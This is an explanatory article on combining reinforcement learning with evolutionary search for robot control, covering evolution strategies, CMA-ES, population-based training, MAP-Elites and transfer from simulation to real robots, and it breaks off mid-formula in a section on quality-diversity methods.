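# Combining robot learning with evolutionary search: methods, transfer to real robots, and safety

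## Robot training in simulation and evolutionary search: the basic ideas

Robot learning is the part of robotics in which a computer, rather than an engineer, works out how a robot should move. Two families of methods do this by trial and error. Reinforcement learning (RL) gradually adjusts a controller to collect more of a numerical reward. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, scores each one, and makes new candidates by varying the best. The two can be used separately or together. Either way, most trials usually take place in a physics simulator, a program that computes how the robot's body would move, before anyone uses a real robot.

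### A four-legged robot learns to walk

A controller, also called a policy, is the function that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot made by ANYbotics. The controller is a neural network that runs fifty times a second. Its inputs are the body's velocity and tilt, the position and speed of every joint, the network's own previous output, and 108 measurements of the ground around the robot. It outputs a target position for each joint, and a simple feedback rule converts these targets into motor torques.

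Training runs in episodes. Each episode starts with the robot on a patch of terrain and a command to walk in some direction at some speed, and ends after 20 seconds, or earlier if the robot's body hits the ground. At every step the simulator computes a reward, which the learning algorithm uses to measure how well the robot is doing. The reward is a weighted sum of nine terms. The main one is exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the gap between commanded and actual velocity in metres per second, so a perfect match gives 1 and an error of half a metre per second gives about 0.37. Other terms subtract points for bouncing, large torques, jerky commands and knocking a knee against something. One term adds points for long steps, which the researchers included because the resulting walk looks better.

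RL searches for the controller π with the largest expected total reward:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and fifty steps a second, a reward four seconds away counts for about 13% of an immediate one. The robot tries actions with some randomness, while a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward usually follows from each situation. The algorithm shifts the controller's weights to make an action more likely in a given situation if it turns out better than the estimate, and less likely if it turns out worse. The gradient, the slope of the expected reward with respect to each weight, gives the direction of the shift.

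For each such update, Rudin and colleagues collected 24 time steps from each of 4,096 simulated robots, and 1,500 updates took under 20 minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU). The total was about 147 million time steps, equivalent to 34 days of walking for one robot. The reward did not prescribe a gait, but the robots always ended up trotting. They often also dragged a leg or held the body at an odd height, so the researchers had to retune the reward weights to get a controller suitable for the real robot.

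Imitation learning uses no reward. A person steers the robot through a task, and training adjusts the network until its actions match the person's in the same situations. This requires enough good demonstrations. A vision-language-action model (VLA) applies the idea at a large scale, using a big pretrained network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Examples are Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, and π0.5, which the company Physical Intelligence released in 2025. Imitation can be combined with RL. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes both RL and supervised training among the later training stages for VLAs.

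### Why simulate, and what it costs

A robot learning to walk falls thousands of times. In simulation, the falls break nothing, and thousands of copies of the robot can train at once. *Isaac Lab* (2025), NVIDIA's report on its simulation framework, adds that data from real robots are biased towards normal conditions because people avoid staging high-speed collisions or hardware failures. Training speed also matters. Rudin and colleagues list earlier walking controllers that took between 12 and 120 hours to train, and a Rubik's cube controller from OpenAI that took several months.

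Robots can also be trained in the real world. The survey *Reinforcement Learning For Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024) covers a method by Smith, Kostrikov and Levine that taught a small four-legged robot to walk in about 20 minutes in the real world as well as in simulation. The main reasons to use simulation are therefore scale, cost and risk, and they are strongest for methods that need very many trials.

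The cost is the reality gap, the difference between how a robot behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the world. Every simulator simplifies contact, friction, motors and sensors somewhere. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, reserve the term for the mismatch between the two environments and measure its effect on a particular controller separately, as a performance gap:

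G(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

A controller that tolerates a range of conditions can perform nearly as well on the real robot as in simulation, even if the simulator is crude. But a small modelling error can cause a large drop in performance if the controller's high score in training depends on that error. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that such controllers may fail on the real robot and endanger people nearby.

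ANYmal's transfer from simulation to the real robot went fairly well. In simulation, it climbed 20-centimetre steps almost every time at a commanded speed of 0.75 metres per second. The real robot also walked up and down stairs, but the map it built from laser scans was poor, mostly at higher speeds, and the team capped its commanded speed at 0.6 metres per second.

### The evolutionary loop

Evolutionary search can train the same network for the same robot without a critic or a gradient. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Evolutionary Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, describe a cycle that all evolutionary algorithms share. For a walking robot it would go like this:

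1. Population: create, say, 100 candidates, each a random list of weights for the network.
2. Fitness: run every candidate for an episode or several, and reduce what happened to a single score, such as the distance walked.
3. Selection: choose parents, favouring high scores.
4. Variation: copy the parents with small random changes (mutation), and perhaps mix the weights of two parents (crossover).
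5. Replacement: score the offspring, decide which of the old and new candidates survive, and go back to step 3.

There are several ways to select parents. *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* explains that roulette-wheel selection needs a score for each candidate, while rank-based selection needs only a sorted list. Tournament selection compares a few candidates and makes the best one a parent, so it needs only a way to tell which of two candidates is better.

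The robot receives a reward at every time step, and fitness is used to rank whole candidates. A reward may encourage a particular way of doing the task, as ANYmal's bonus for long steps does, while fitness can be based on the outcome alone. Designers may use one measure for both, but several methods that combine evolution with RL depend on keeping them separate.

### What gradients and evolution each need

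An RL algorithm gets 1,000 rewards from one full 20-second episode, each tied to a situation and an action, while evolutionary search gets only one number. Li and colleagues say this loss of detail is a major reason evolutionary search needs so many more trials.

Evolutionary search requires only a way to vary a candidate and a way to score it, so the candidate can be a computer program or the shape of a leg. Gradient-based RL doesn't require a differentiable simulator either, but it does require a controller with continuous weights that it can adjust in small steps. Evolutionary evaluations are also independent of one another, which makes them easy to spread over many processors.

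Gradient methods tend to get stuck at local optima. A robot that has learned to crouch safely may find that every small change makes it fall, so the gradient doesn't lead it towards walking. RL is also sensitive to its settings and struggles when rewards are rare. Evolutionary search uses a population, which can cover many starting points at once and so has a better chance of escaping local optima. But random variation wastes many trials, and Li and colleagues note that results depend heavily on how the designer chooses to vary the candidates. Evolution also stalls if every candidate scores zero, because there are then no differences in score to select on.

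Neither evolutionary search nor RL is best on every task. *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning* (Risi and Miikkulainen, 2026), a set of lecture slides, reviews a comparison on Atari video games in which two evolutionary methods and two RL methods each performed best on different games. Even random search beat RL on several games. The results date from 2017 and cover only games, so they are weak evidence about any particular robot, but they are evidence against ranking one approach above the other in general.

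### One loop inside another

Most of the combined methods share a structure that *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) draws as two loops. The outer loop is the evolutionary cycle. In the inner loop, a robot interacts with its environment, and in many methods it learns by RL as it does. For example, the candidates might be settings for the RL algorithm, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights). The outer loop generates 50 combinations of settings, the inner loop trains a walking controller under each, and the outer loop keeps and varies the combinations whose controllers walked best.

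An evolutionary search that trains 50 candidates with RL in each of 30 generations needs 1,500 training runs. At 20 minutes a run, that takes 500 hours on one GPU. At 120 hours a run, it would take more than 20 years. By shortening each run, fast simulators made it practical to use RL inside evolutionary search.

A designer then has to choose what the offspring inherit. In a Darwinian scheme, each new candidate inherits its settings or its body plan and learns from scratch, while in a Lamarckian scheme it also inherits what its parent learned. Bai and colleagues call the Darwinian version inefficient because every generation discards what the previous one learned. *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* supports this view with an experiment in which robots had to visit a series of target points and the same task score served as both fitness and reward. After 30 generations,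 the Lamarckian populations were about 25% fitter than the Darwinian ones.

Li and colleagues also cover hybrids that don't nest the loops. In some, RL helps an evolutionary algorithm choose its mutations. In others, the two run side by side and exchange solutions. Still, the nested arrangement is the easiest way to see how many parts of a robot project evolution can act on.

| What evolves | One candidate | What happens inside the loop |
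|---|---|---|
| Controller weights | A list of numbers for the network | The robot runs episodes, sometimes with RL in between |
| Training settings | A learning rate, a discount and similar choices | RL trains a controller under those settings |
| Collection of behaviours | One way of moving, among many that the search keeps | The robot runs an episode; the search records its score and how it moved |
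| Reward | A formula or program that awards points | RL trains on that reward; a separate fitness judges the result |
| Program | The source code of a controller | The code drives the robot |
| Body | Limb lengths, joints, motors | A controller learns to drive that body |
| Simulator | Values for friction, mass, delay | The search compares simulated motion with measurements from the real robot |

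### From evolved robots to deep RL

*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) traces the idea of evolving robots to Alan Turing, who suggested in the 1950s that intelligent machines would be too hard to design by hand and that mutation and selection might produce them instead. Experiments with robots began in the early 1990s. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows populations of several hundred simulated creatures made of blocks, whose bodies and control circuits evolved together until they could swim, walk, jump or compete for a green cube. The creatures existed only in simulation, and some scored well in ways the experiment did not intend.

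Other groups evolved controllers for physical robots. *Neurorobotics*, a retrospective on brain-inspired robots, credits Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano with establishing evolutionary robotics as a field. In one experiment that Floreano and Keller describe, a small two-wheeled robot had eight distance sensors connected to two motor neurons. In fewer than 100 generations, populations of 80 evolved to drive round a maze without collisions. The researchers set no speed limit, but the best robots drove at about half their top speed because their sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds and faster robots hit the walls. In another experiment, populations of 100 evolved on real hardware for 200 generations, or about 20,000 evaluations. The best robots explored an arena and returned to recharge with about 10% of their simulated battery left. Evolving on hardware is slow, but *Real World Morphological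 Evolution is Feasible* (2020) argues that it is the only approach that could bypass the reality gap completely.

Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, built robots whose bodies had evolved in simulation. They began with 200 empty machines and let mutation add bars, motors and artificial neurons, with distance travelled as the fitness. Nothing moved for several tens of generations, since movement requires at least a changing neural signal and a motor attached to it. After 300 to 600 generations, they 3D-printed three of the winners in plastic and snapped in the motors by hand. The first machine travelled 38.5 centimetres in simulation and 38.4 in reality, after a correction for its smaller printed size. The second fell from 59.6 to 22.5, and the third from 85.1 to 23.4, mainly because their limbs slipped on the real floor. Choosing by simulated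 fitness alone would have selected the third machine, which lost the most distance in reality, over the first, which travelled furthest there, though three machines are a tiny sample.

Over the following two decades, robot learning shifted mainly to deep RL (RL with large neural networks). Gradient methods learn efficiently from every step of an episode, and GPU simulators generate enormous numbers of steps. Aljalbout and colleagues credit transfer from simulation with robust walking on rough ground, dexterous handling of objects, and drones that outraced human champions. Evolution regained attention in 2017, after OpenAI trained controllers with an evolution strategy, a method that randomly perturbs the weights and moves them towards the perturbations that scored well. Much of the later work combines evolution with RL rather than using it as a replacement.

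### What a general-purpose robot would have to do

A general-purpose robot can do many different tasks in places and with objects it was not trained on. To test for that, an examiner would take the robot into buildings its developers had never used and give it unfamiliar objects and a long list of dissimilar jobs, without changing the controller at any point. The examiner would count successes, damage and requests for human help. The test sites must also have played no part in choosing the controller. If a search picks the best of 1,000 controllers by their performance in ten kitchens, the winner's results in those kitchens are weak evidence of how well it would do in another. Duration also matters, and *Physical AI* treats the step from successful attempts to sustained physical output as a separate problem.

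ANYmal's controller can only walk, so it would fail immediately at any other task. The training method is much more general. Rudin and colleagues reused it, with the same reward, on an older ANYmal and on an ANYmal carrying an arm. They also used it on a smaller four-legged robot after some adjustments, and on the two-legged robot Cassie after adding a reward for standing on one foot. Each robot needed a new training run, which produced another walking controller.

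## Evolving the weights and training settings of a neural controller

In a training run like ANYmal's, evolutionary search can adjust the network's weights, either instead of gradient-based RL or alongside it. Alternatively, it can leave the weights to RL and adjust RL's training settings, such as the learning rate. How well evolution works depends largely on how many numbers it has to adjust.

### How an evolution strategy finds a direction

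The basic evolutionary loop keeps the best candidates and throws away the rest. An evolution strategy (ES) gets information from the bad ones too. It starts from one set of weights θ, makes n copies with random Gaussian noise added, and runs each copy for an episode. Then it averages the perturbations, weighting each by the score J that its copy earned:

g = (1 / nσ²) · Σ J(θ + εᵢ) εᵢ, with εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

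Here σ is the typical size of the noise. The algorithm then moves the weights θ in the direction g, to θ + αg, where α is the step size.

Suppose the controller has a single parameter x, currently 1, and its score is −(x − 2)², so the best value is 2. With σ = 0.1, one perturbation is +0.1 and the other is −0.1. At x = 1.1 the score is −0.81, which contributes −0.81 × 0.1 / 0.01 = −8.1. At x = 0.9 the score is −1.21, which contributes −1.21 × (−0.1) / 0.01 = +12.1. The average is 2.0, which equals the true slope, −2(x − 2), at x = 1. The match is exact because the score is a parabola and the two perturbations mirror each other. Most other scores would give some error.

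Neither contribution was close to 2.0 by itself. Most of each came from the overall level of the score, which carries no information about direction and cancels only when the perturbations come in mirrored pairs. Many implementations therefore use such pairs and the difference between their two scores.

The formula works even when J has no usable slope. The ES tries to increase the average score of the weights around θ, which is ∫ J(x) p(x − θ) dx, where p is the density of the noise. Since θ appears only inside p, differentiating the integral doesn't require differentiating J. For Gaussian noise the slope of log p is ε/σ², which gives the formula above. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give this derivation in *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* for a score that is 1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails. That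 score is flat almost everywhere, but its average over perturbed copies is a success rate, which changes smoothly. The estimate is still zero if every copy fails.

Two trials were enough in one dimension, but a network with 10,000 weights needs many more. Each perturbation changes all the weights at once, and a single score can't show which changes helped. The estimate is still right on average, but it is noisy unless averaged over many trials.

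### CMA-ES and the number of parameters

A plain ES perturbs every weight by the same typical amount. That is wasteful if a tiny change to one weight tips the robot over while another weight hardly matters. CMA-ES learns the shape of the noise as it goes. *Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Methods in Continuous Control* (2017) gives its sampling rule as

θᵢ ~ μ + σ N(0, Σ)

where μ is the centre of the search, σ the overall step size and Σ the covariance matrix, which sets how far to perturb in each direction. After scoring a generation, the algorithm moves μ towards the best candidates and updates σ and Σ. If two weights help only when they rise together, good candidates will tend to have both raised, and Σ stretches so that later candidates vary along that diagonal.

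The CMA-ES covariance matrix has n(n + 1)/2 separate entries for n parameters. That is 5,050 for 100 parameters, about 50 million for 10,000, and 500 billion for a million. Large matrices are hard to store, and the algorithm also has to estimate every entry from perhaps a few dozen scores per generation. CMA-ES therefore suits problems with tens or hundreds of parameters, including simulator calibration. A "separable" variant for larger problems learns one step size per parameter and ignores how parameters interact.

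Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, measured how the number of trainable parameters affects the choice between evolution and gradients. They froze OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with seven billion weights, and attached a small adapter with between 8 and 384 trainable parameters. The goal was to make a simulated arm carry objects higher while still succeeding at least 90% of the time. They trained each adapter on two bowl-moving tasks, once with separable CMA-ES and once with GRPO, a gradient-based RL method that compares several attempts from the same starting position. They used eight other tasks to check what the model had forgotten.

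With 256 numbers, CMA-ES raised the carrying height by 120 and 135 millimetres on the two training tasks, and GRPO raised it by 85 and 44. But success on the eight other tasks fell from 96% to 24% with CMA-ES and to 54% with GRPO. Tcheng and Zhu scaled down each adapter's effect until success on those tasks rose to 90%. The table shows the remaining height gain, converted to millimetres and averaged over the two training tasks.

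| Trainable numbers | CMA-ES (mm) | GRPO (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 32 | 13 | 15 |
| 64 | 14 | 13 |
| 96 | 18 | 10 |
| 128 | 13 | 26 |
| 256 | 10 | 36 |
| 384 | 9 | 28 |

Each entry comes from a single training run, so the small differences in the upper rows mean little. The gap is large from 128 numbers up, even though CMA-ES had 2.4 to 4.8 times as many episodes. Tcheng and Zhu attribute this to the ranking of random perturbations carrying less information as the number of dimensions grows, while GRPO can credit individual actions within an attempt. The crossover at around 100 numbers would probably fall elsewhere for a different model or task.

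### Combining evolution with gradient-based RL

Since gradients handle many weights better and evolution can use any score, it makes sense to try both on one controller. Shauharda Khadka and Kagan Tumer published the best-known early version, evolutionary reinforcement learning, in 2018. A population of controllers runs full episodes, with selection and mutation based on total scores. Every step of those episodes also goes into a shared memory, which a separate gradient-based learner uses to train its own controller. Occasionally, the method copies the learner's weights into the population in place of a weak member. Selection then breeds from the copy if it scores well and removes it if it scores badly. The method thus uses the step-by-step rewards that evolution does not use, and the learner trains on more varied behaviour than it would produce alone.

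*ES-SAC* (Ayyildiz and Polat, 2026) combines an evolution strategy (ES) with soft actor-critic (SAC), a gradient-based RL algorithm that also rewards some randomness in the actions. On a simulated two-legged robot, this hybrid earned more reward on average and learned more steadily than hybrids of an ES with two other RL algorithms, TD3 and DDPG. The TD3 hybrid finished the course faster but was less stable, and Ayyildiz and Polat warn against judging controllers by total reward alone. Because all three methods were hybrids, the comparison can help in choosing a gradient-based algorithm to pair with an ES, but it doesn't show how much the ES adds.

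Evolution can also run before RL starts. In *Evolutionary Warm-Starts for Reinforcement Learning in Industrial Continuous Control*, Maus, Frank and Glasmachers (2026) used CMA-ES to find good action sequences for an industrial sorting benchmark and gave them to RL agents as demonstrations. The agents then trained more reliably and performed better. Maus et al. present the study as a proof of concept, and its benchmark is a sorting process, not a robot.

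Calì, Sinigaglia and colleagues (2025) reversed the order in *Finetuning Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Evolutionary Strategies*. One of their tasks was the cartpole, in which a cart has to swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there. The goal was to swing the pole up as fast as possible, but the swing-up time is a poor reward for RL because it is known only after the episode ends. They therefore trained with SAC on a substitute reward, the distance of the pole's tip from the upright position. Then they switched to an ES that optimised the swing-up time directly, with 40 candidates per generation and a separate step size for each weight.

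The ES cut the average swing-up time of ten SAC-trained controllers from 2.085 seconds to 1.135, while another 1,000 episodes of SAC cut it only to 1.565. For controllers trained with TD3, the ES reduced the time from 2.525 seconds to 1.345, compared with 2.115 after more TD3 training. When the ES started from random weights, it found no working controller in the time available, so RL was needed to reach an initial solution.

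Part of this gain may have arisen because the ES trained with the same time step as the final evaluation, 0.05 seconds, while RL trained with 0.01. The gains were much smaller on a harder task, swinging up a double pendulum with a motor at only one of its two joints. Average competition scores rose from 0.497 to 0.525 with the motor at the second joint, and from 0.521 to 0.544 with it at the first, a gain smaller than the spread between the five trained controllers. Calì and colleagues added noise to the actions during the ES stage because they expected that it would otherwise settle on one fast but fragile movement.

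### Fine-tuning a vision-language-action model

A VLA has so many weights that searching them directly is unattractive. Yao and colleagues add that a small change to a deep network's weights can grow into a movement that the robot can't perform safely. They perturb the planned movement instead of the weights.

The VLA generates movements by flow matching, which gradually transforms random noise into a sequence of actions. The same scene can therefore produce different movements, some of which succeed. The method searches over these movements by adding a little noise to each one, executing the result and recording whether the task succeeded. It then adjusts the network's weights with an ordinary gradient update, computed by backpropagation, which shifts the output towards perturbed movements that worked and away from those that failed.

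On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, average success rose from 94.8% to 97.2%. Yao and colleagues call this comparable to the improvement from πRL, an RL method that took a different VLA, π0.5, from 96.9% to 98.3%. Both methods removed a little under half of the remaining failures, which supports their claim, though the different starting points limit the comparison. The model practised on the same tasks it was tested on, so these results don't show that it learned anything useful for new tasks.

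They also ran the method on a real two-armed AgiBot G1, which had to grasp a pink bowl. After training on 300 human demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 32 of 100 attempts. This rose to 36 after 50 updates, 44 after 100 and 54 after 150. Each update used ten movements, eight of them successful, so 150 updates used 1,500 movements. The robot probably made well over 1,500 attempts, since at a success rate of one in three it takes about 25 attempts to collect eight successes. The team had to smooth every perturbed movement before the robot executed it, because raw noise made the joints oscillate.

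### Population-based training

Evolving the settings of RL avoids the problem of too many weights, since there are usually only a dozen or so settings that matter. But training a controller to completion under each combination is slow, and the best settings early in training may be bad ones later. Population-based training (PBT) changes them during training. Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023), in *DexPBT*, applied it to a simulated seven-joint arm with a 16-joint, four-fingered hand, and to pairs of these. The inner learner was PPO, a common gradient-based RL algorithm. In the basic experiment, PBT went as follows:

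1. Start eight RL runs, each on its own GPU, and leave them alone for 200 million simulation steps. Without this delay, copies of one lucky run could fill the whole population.
2. After that, rank the runs by fitness every 20 million steps.
3. Let the top 30% continue unchanged.
4. Let the middle 40% keep their weights but mutate their settings. Each setting has a 20% chance of changing, by a random factor between 1.1 and 1.5 up or down.
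5. Replace each run in the bottom 30% with the weights of a random run from the top group and a mutated copy of its settings.
6. Give a run with new settings 50 million steps to adapt before ranking it again.

This is Lamarckian inheritance. The training settings included the discount factor, limits on how much each update can change the controller, and the relative weights of the reward terms.

The fitness was separate from the reward, which gave points for moving the hand to the object, lifting it and bringing it closer to the target. Training began with a placement tolerance of 7.5 centimetres, which was tightened gradually to 1 centimetre as the controller improved. Until a run reached 1 centimetre, its fitness came mostly from the tolerance it had reached, and afterwards from its number of consecutive successes. PBT could therefore change the reward weights without inflating a run's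 fitness.

Petrenko and colleagues compared the best of eight PBT runs with the best of eight ordinary PPO runs, using the same amount of computing. PBT did better on all five tasks, and on three of them ordinary PPO achieved only trivial performance. In the hardest one-armed task, which required moving an object through a series of positions and orientations, none of the eight ordinary runs reached the 1-centimetre tolerance. In the task where two arms passed the object between them, the best PBT controller made almost 40 placements in a row out of a possible 50. On the one-armed task, a population of 32 exceeded 42. For some orientations, its best controller put the object back on the table, turned it there and picked it up again, which was slower but made a drop less likely.

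It is less clear why PBT won, because it both tunes the settings and keeps moving computing power from bad runs to good ones, while the ordinary runs did neither. An experiment that copied good runs without mutating their settings would separate the two effects. Bai and colleagues point out that PBT favours whichever runs are ahead at the moment and can discard runs that would have overtaken them. FIRE PBT, a later variant, addresses this by taking into account how quickly a run is improving.

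All of these results come from simulation. The controllers knew the object's exact position and speed, which a real robot would have to estimate from cameras. They also moved aggressively, at the robot's limits, which Petrenko and colleagues say could damage real equipment. *Isaac Lab* recreates these hand-and-arm tasks, so other groups can try the approach on a newer simulator.

### ES-trained controllers on real robots

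*Rapidly Adaptable Legged Robots via Evolutionary Meta-Learning* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2020), from Google, provided the best early evidence that an ES can help a real robot adapt. The robot was the Minitaur, a small four-legged machine with eight motors. Meta-learning here means finding starting weights that are easy to improve with a little practice. In simulation, an ES perturbed the starting weights, gave each version a short practice period with randomly chosen physics, and scored how well it walked afterwards.

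The real robot practiced in five rounds. In each round, it tried ten random variations of its current weights for one three-second episode each and kept the best. This took 50 episodes, or 150 seconds of walking. A motion-capture system measured the robot's speed for the reward.

In one test, the researchers cut the supply voltage from 16.8 to 10 volts, far below anything in training, and put a 500-gram weight on the robot's right side. The robot veered right at first, but after the 50 episodes it walked much straighter and its total reward had doubled. In another test, they replaced its rubber feet with tennis balls, and practice made it walk further. A gradient-based meta-learning method given the same 50 episodes did not help in the first test and made the robot perform worse in the second. Song and colleagues think this is because policy gradients need random actions to learn from, which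 add to the noise from the robot's feet slipping and hitting the ground. An ES varies the weights instead, so each version of the controller can act without added noise.

The adapted controller also beat one trained with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics during training to make the controller tolerate a range of conditions. But the researchers trained that controller with an evolution strategy too. In their simulations, a domain-randomised controller trained with gradients did very well without any adaptation, and they don't report testing one on the robot. Song and Yang (2020), in *Exploring Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Robotics*, call the work the first successful use of evolution strategies for adaptation on a robot. That holds for evolution strategies in the narrow sense, since other evolutionary algorithms had run on wheeled robots since the 1990s. The controllers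 had fewer than 130 parameters.

Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot used much larger networks, trained only in simulation. D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, mounted a six-joint industrial arm on two sliding rails and gave it 17 skills, such as returning a serve with topspin or hitting fast to the left. Each skill was a separate network of about 10,000 parameters. An ES called Blackbox Gradient Sensing trained these networks and the one that chose between forehand and backhand. The general forehand and backhand skills each took roughly 2.4 billion simulation steps on 6,000 parallel workers. The specialised skills started from existing ones and took another 300 million to 1.2 billion steps.

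They chose an ES because controllers trained with PPO or SAC moved more jerkily. They suspect the skills transferred well without further training on the robot because the ES controllers moved more smoothly and perhaps overfit less to the simulator.

The robot played 29 people it had never faced and won 13 matches. It beat all the beginners and 55% of the intermediate players, and lost to everyone more advanced. Because the robot couldn't serve, the rules were changed so that the human served every point. Transfer from simulation was good but not perfect. The skill the robot used most in rallies, a fast backhand, landed 70% of balls in simulation and 41% in the matches, partly because opponents were playing difficult shots on purpose.

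The ES was only partly responsible for this record. Hand-written rules helped to pick the skill for each ball, and a simple learning algorithm adjusted those choices to the opponent during the match. The team also had the robot play people in seven rounds, adding their shots to the training set and retraining each time. Nobody repeated the matches with PPO-trained skills for comparison.

Other table-tennis robots have since gone further. The humanoid in *HITTER* (2025) combines a planner for the ball's path with an RL-trained controller for the whole body, and it kept up rallies of up to 106 shots with people. Sony AI built its robot Ace specifically to play professionals. In *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) report that Ace beat eight of the nine it faced in spring 2026. They note that no commercial industrial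 robot was fast enough for that, so much of the progress since 2024 may be due to better hardware. AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) describes Ace's control as model-free reinforcement learning. This probably means a gradient method, but D'Ambrosio and colleagues also use the term RL for their ES-trained agent. Either way, table tennis is no longer an example of an ES holding the best result on a real robot.

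### The cost in trials

The main objection to evolving weights is that it takes too many trials. Each base skill of the table-tennis robot took about 16 times as many simulation steps as ANYmal's walking controller, which Rudin and colleagues trained with gradients. This comparison is rough because returning fast balls is a different problem from walking. Tcheng and Zhu offer a closer one, since both of their methods trained the same adapters for the same purpose. Evolution used several times as many episodes as the other method and still did worse when the adapter was large.

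The usual reply is that simulated trials are quick to run and can run in parallel. An ES also needs no backpropagation. In Tcheng and Zhu's experiments, an average CMA-ES run took 4.6 hours and an average GRPO run took 7.8, even though CMA-ES used more episodes. Simulators have also become much faster. On eight GPUs, *Isaac Lab* runs over 900,000 steps a second, including learning time, on a task where an arm and hand grasp and lift. At that speed, 2.4 billion steps would take about 45 minutes, and the 320 billion steps that Petrenko and colleagues used for their largest population would take about four days.

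Fast simulators make an evolution strategy (ES) practical, but they also speed up gradient-based RL, and the ES still needs more trials. The extra trials are easiest to justify when the ES does something that gradient-based methods can't do well, such as optimising a swing-up time.

The reply doesn't work for real robots, because at the table-tennis robot's rate of 50 decisions a second, 2.4 billion decisions would take about a year and a half of continuous play. Evolution was practical on the Minitaur and the AgiBot because the searches were small. The Minitaur search covered fewer than 130 weights, and the AgiBot search covered slight variations of movements that the robot had already learned.

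## Evolving a collection of different behaviours

Evolution strategies and population-based training usually produce one controller, the best the search found. That controller can depend on every part of the robot working. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) gives an example using a six-legged robot with a standard hand-designed gait, in which two sets of three legs take turns on the ground. With this gait, the robot walked at 0.24 metres per second when intact and at about 0.04 with one leg missing. It could still reach 0.21 without that leg, but only with a different gait.

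Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of behaviours that each perform well and differ from one another. Saving the next-best solutions from an ordinary search doesn't help much, because they tend to be similar to the best one. With a diverse collection, a damaged robot can try other behaviours instead of learning from scratch. Testers can use the same kind of search to collect different ways a controller fails.

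### How MAP-Elites fills its grid

The best-known method is MAP-Elites, short for "multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites", which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in detail. The designer supplies a score, such as walking speed, and a few behaviour descriptors, which measure how the robot behaves rather than how well. For a two-legged robot, the descriptors might be the share of time that each foot spends on the ground. Cutting each descriptor into five intervals gives a grid of 25 cells. The search then goes as follows:

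1. Run a batch of random controllers and record the score and descriptors of each.
2. Put each controller into the cell that matches its descriptors. If several belong in one cell, keep the best.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random, copy its controller and mutate the copy.
4. Run the copy and record its score and descriptors.
5. If the matching cell is empty, store the copy there. If the cell has an occupant, the copy replaces it only if it scores better.
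6. Go back to step 3 until the computing budget runs out.

A hopping gait at 0.1 metres per second can stay in the collection alongside a walking gait at 0.4 because the two occupy different cells. A hop at 0.12 would replace the slower hop because both belong in the same cell.

The copy often lands in a different cell from its parent. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of some stored solutions and found ancestors in many regions of the grid, so a mediocre solution of one type can lead to a good one of another. In preliminary experiments on a small pattern-recognition task, MAP-Elites found a better single network than an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance.

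Some cells stay empty because the behaviour is impossible. For example, no gait keeps all of a robot's feet in the air all the time. The search may also miss behaviours that are possible. On a simulated version of the six-legged robot, Cully and colleagues filled 83% of the cells after 20 million trials, and the fastest gait reached 0.40 metres per second. Generating the same number of gaits at random filled 55% of the cells, and the fastest gait reached 0.21 metres per second.

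### What gradients added

Those gaits had only 36 parameters. Random mutation works much less well on neural networks. *Diversity Policy Gradient for Sample Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) notes that MAP-Elites with mutation alone failed to produce good network controllers where a gradient-assisted version, PGA-MAP-Elites, succeeded. PGA-MAP-Elites keeps the grid and its replacement rule, but mutates only half of the copies and improves the other half with gradients. To improve a copy with gradients, it stores every step of every trial, trains a critic on these steps, and adjusts the copy's weights to favour actions that the critic rates highly.

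*Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully, 2022) tested the algorithm on four simulated walking robots, using neural networks with about 20,000 weights as controllers. The algorithm produced the best collection on all four robots, and its best single controller matched or beat that of TD3, a purely gradient-based method. A MAP-Elites variant that used CMA-ES could not finish its million trials in three days on 32 processor cores, because its covariance matrix had about 400 million entries. The gradients were essential only early in the search, before it had found regions with good controllers.

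Gradients also reduced the effect of lucky trials. MAP-Elites normally judges a controller on one trial, so if the starting pose varies, a controller can score well once and keep its cell over more consistent ones. When Flageat and colleagues reran every stored controller 50 times and sorted the collection again by average results, every method's collection got worse, but PGA-MAP-Elites lost a smaller share than plain MAP-Elites on three of the four robots. Running each candidate ten times before storing it also helps, but requires ten times as many trials.

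Later methods put the whole collection into one network. *MAP-Elites with Descriptor-Conditioned Gradients and Archive Distillation into a Single Policy* (2023) keeps the archive and also distils it into a single controller. Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic*, drop the archive. Their network receives the desired descriptors z as an extra input, so z = (0.1, 0.6) asks for a gait with the first foot on the ground 10% of the time and the second 60%. Training then maximises

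(1 − λ) · V − λ · ‖d − z‖

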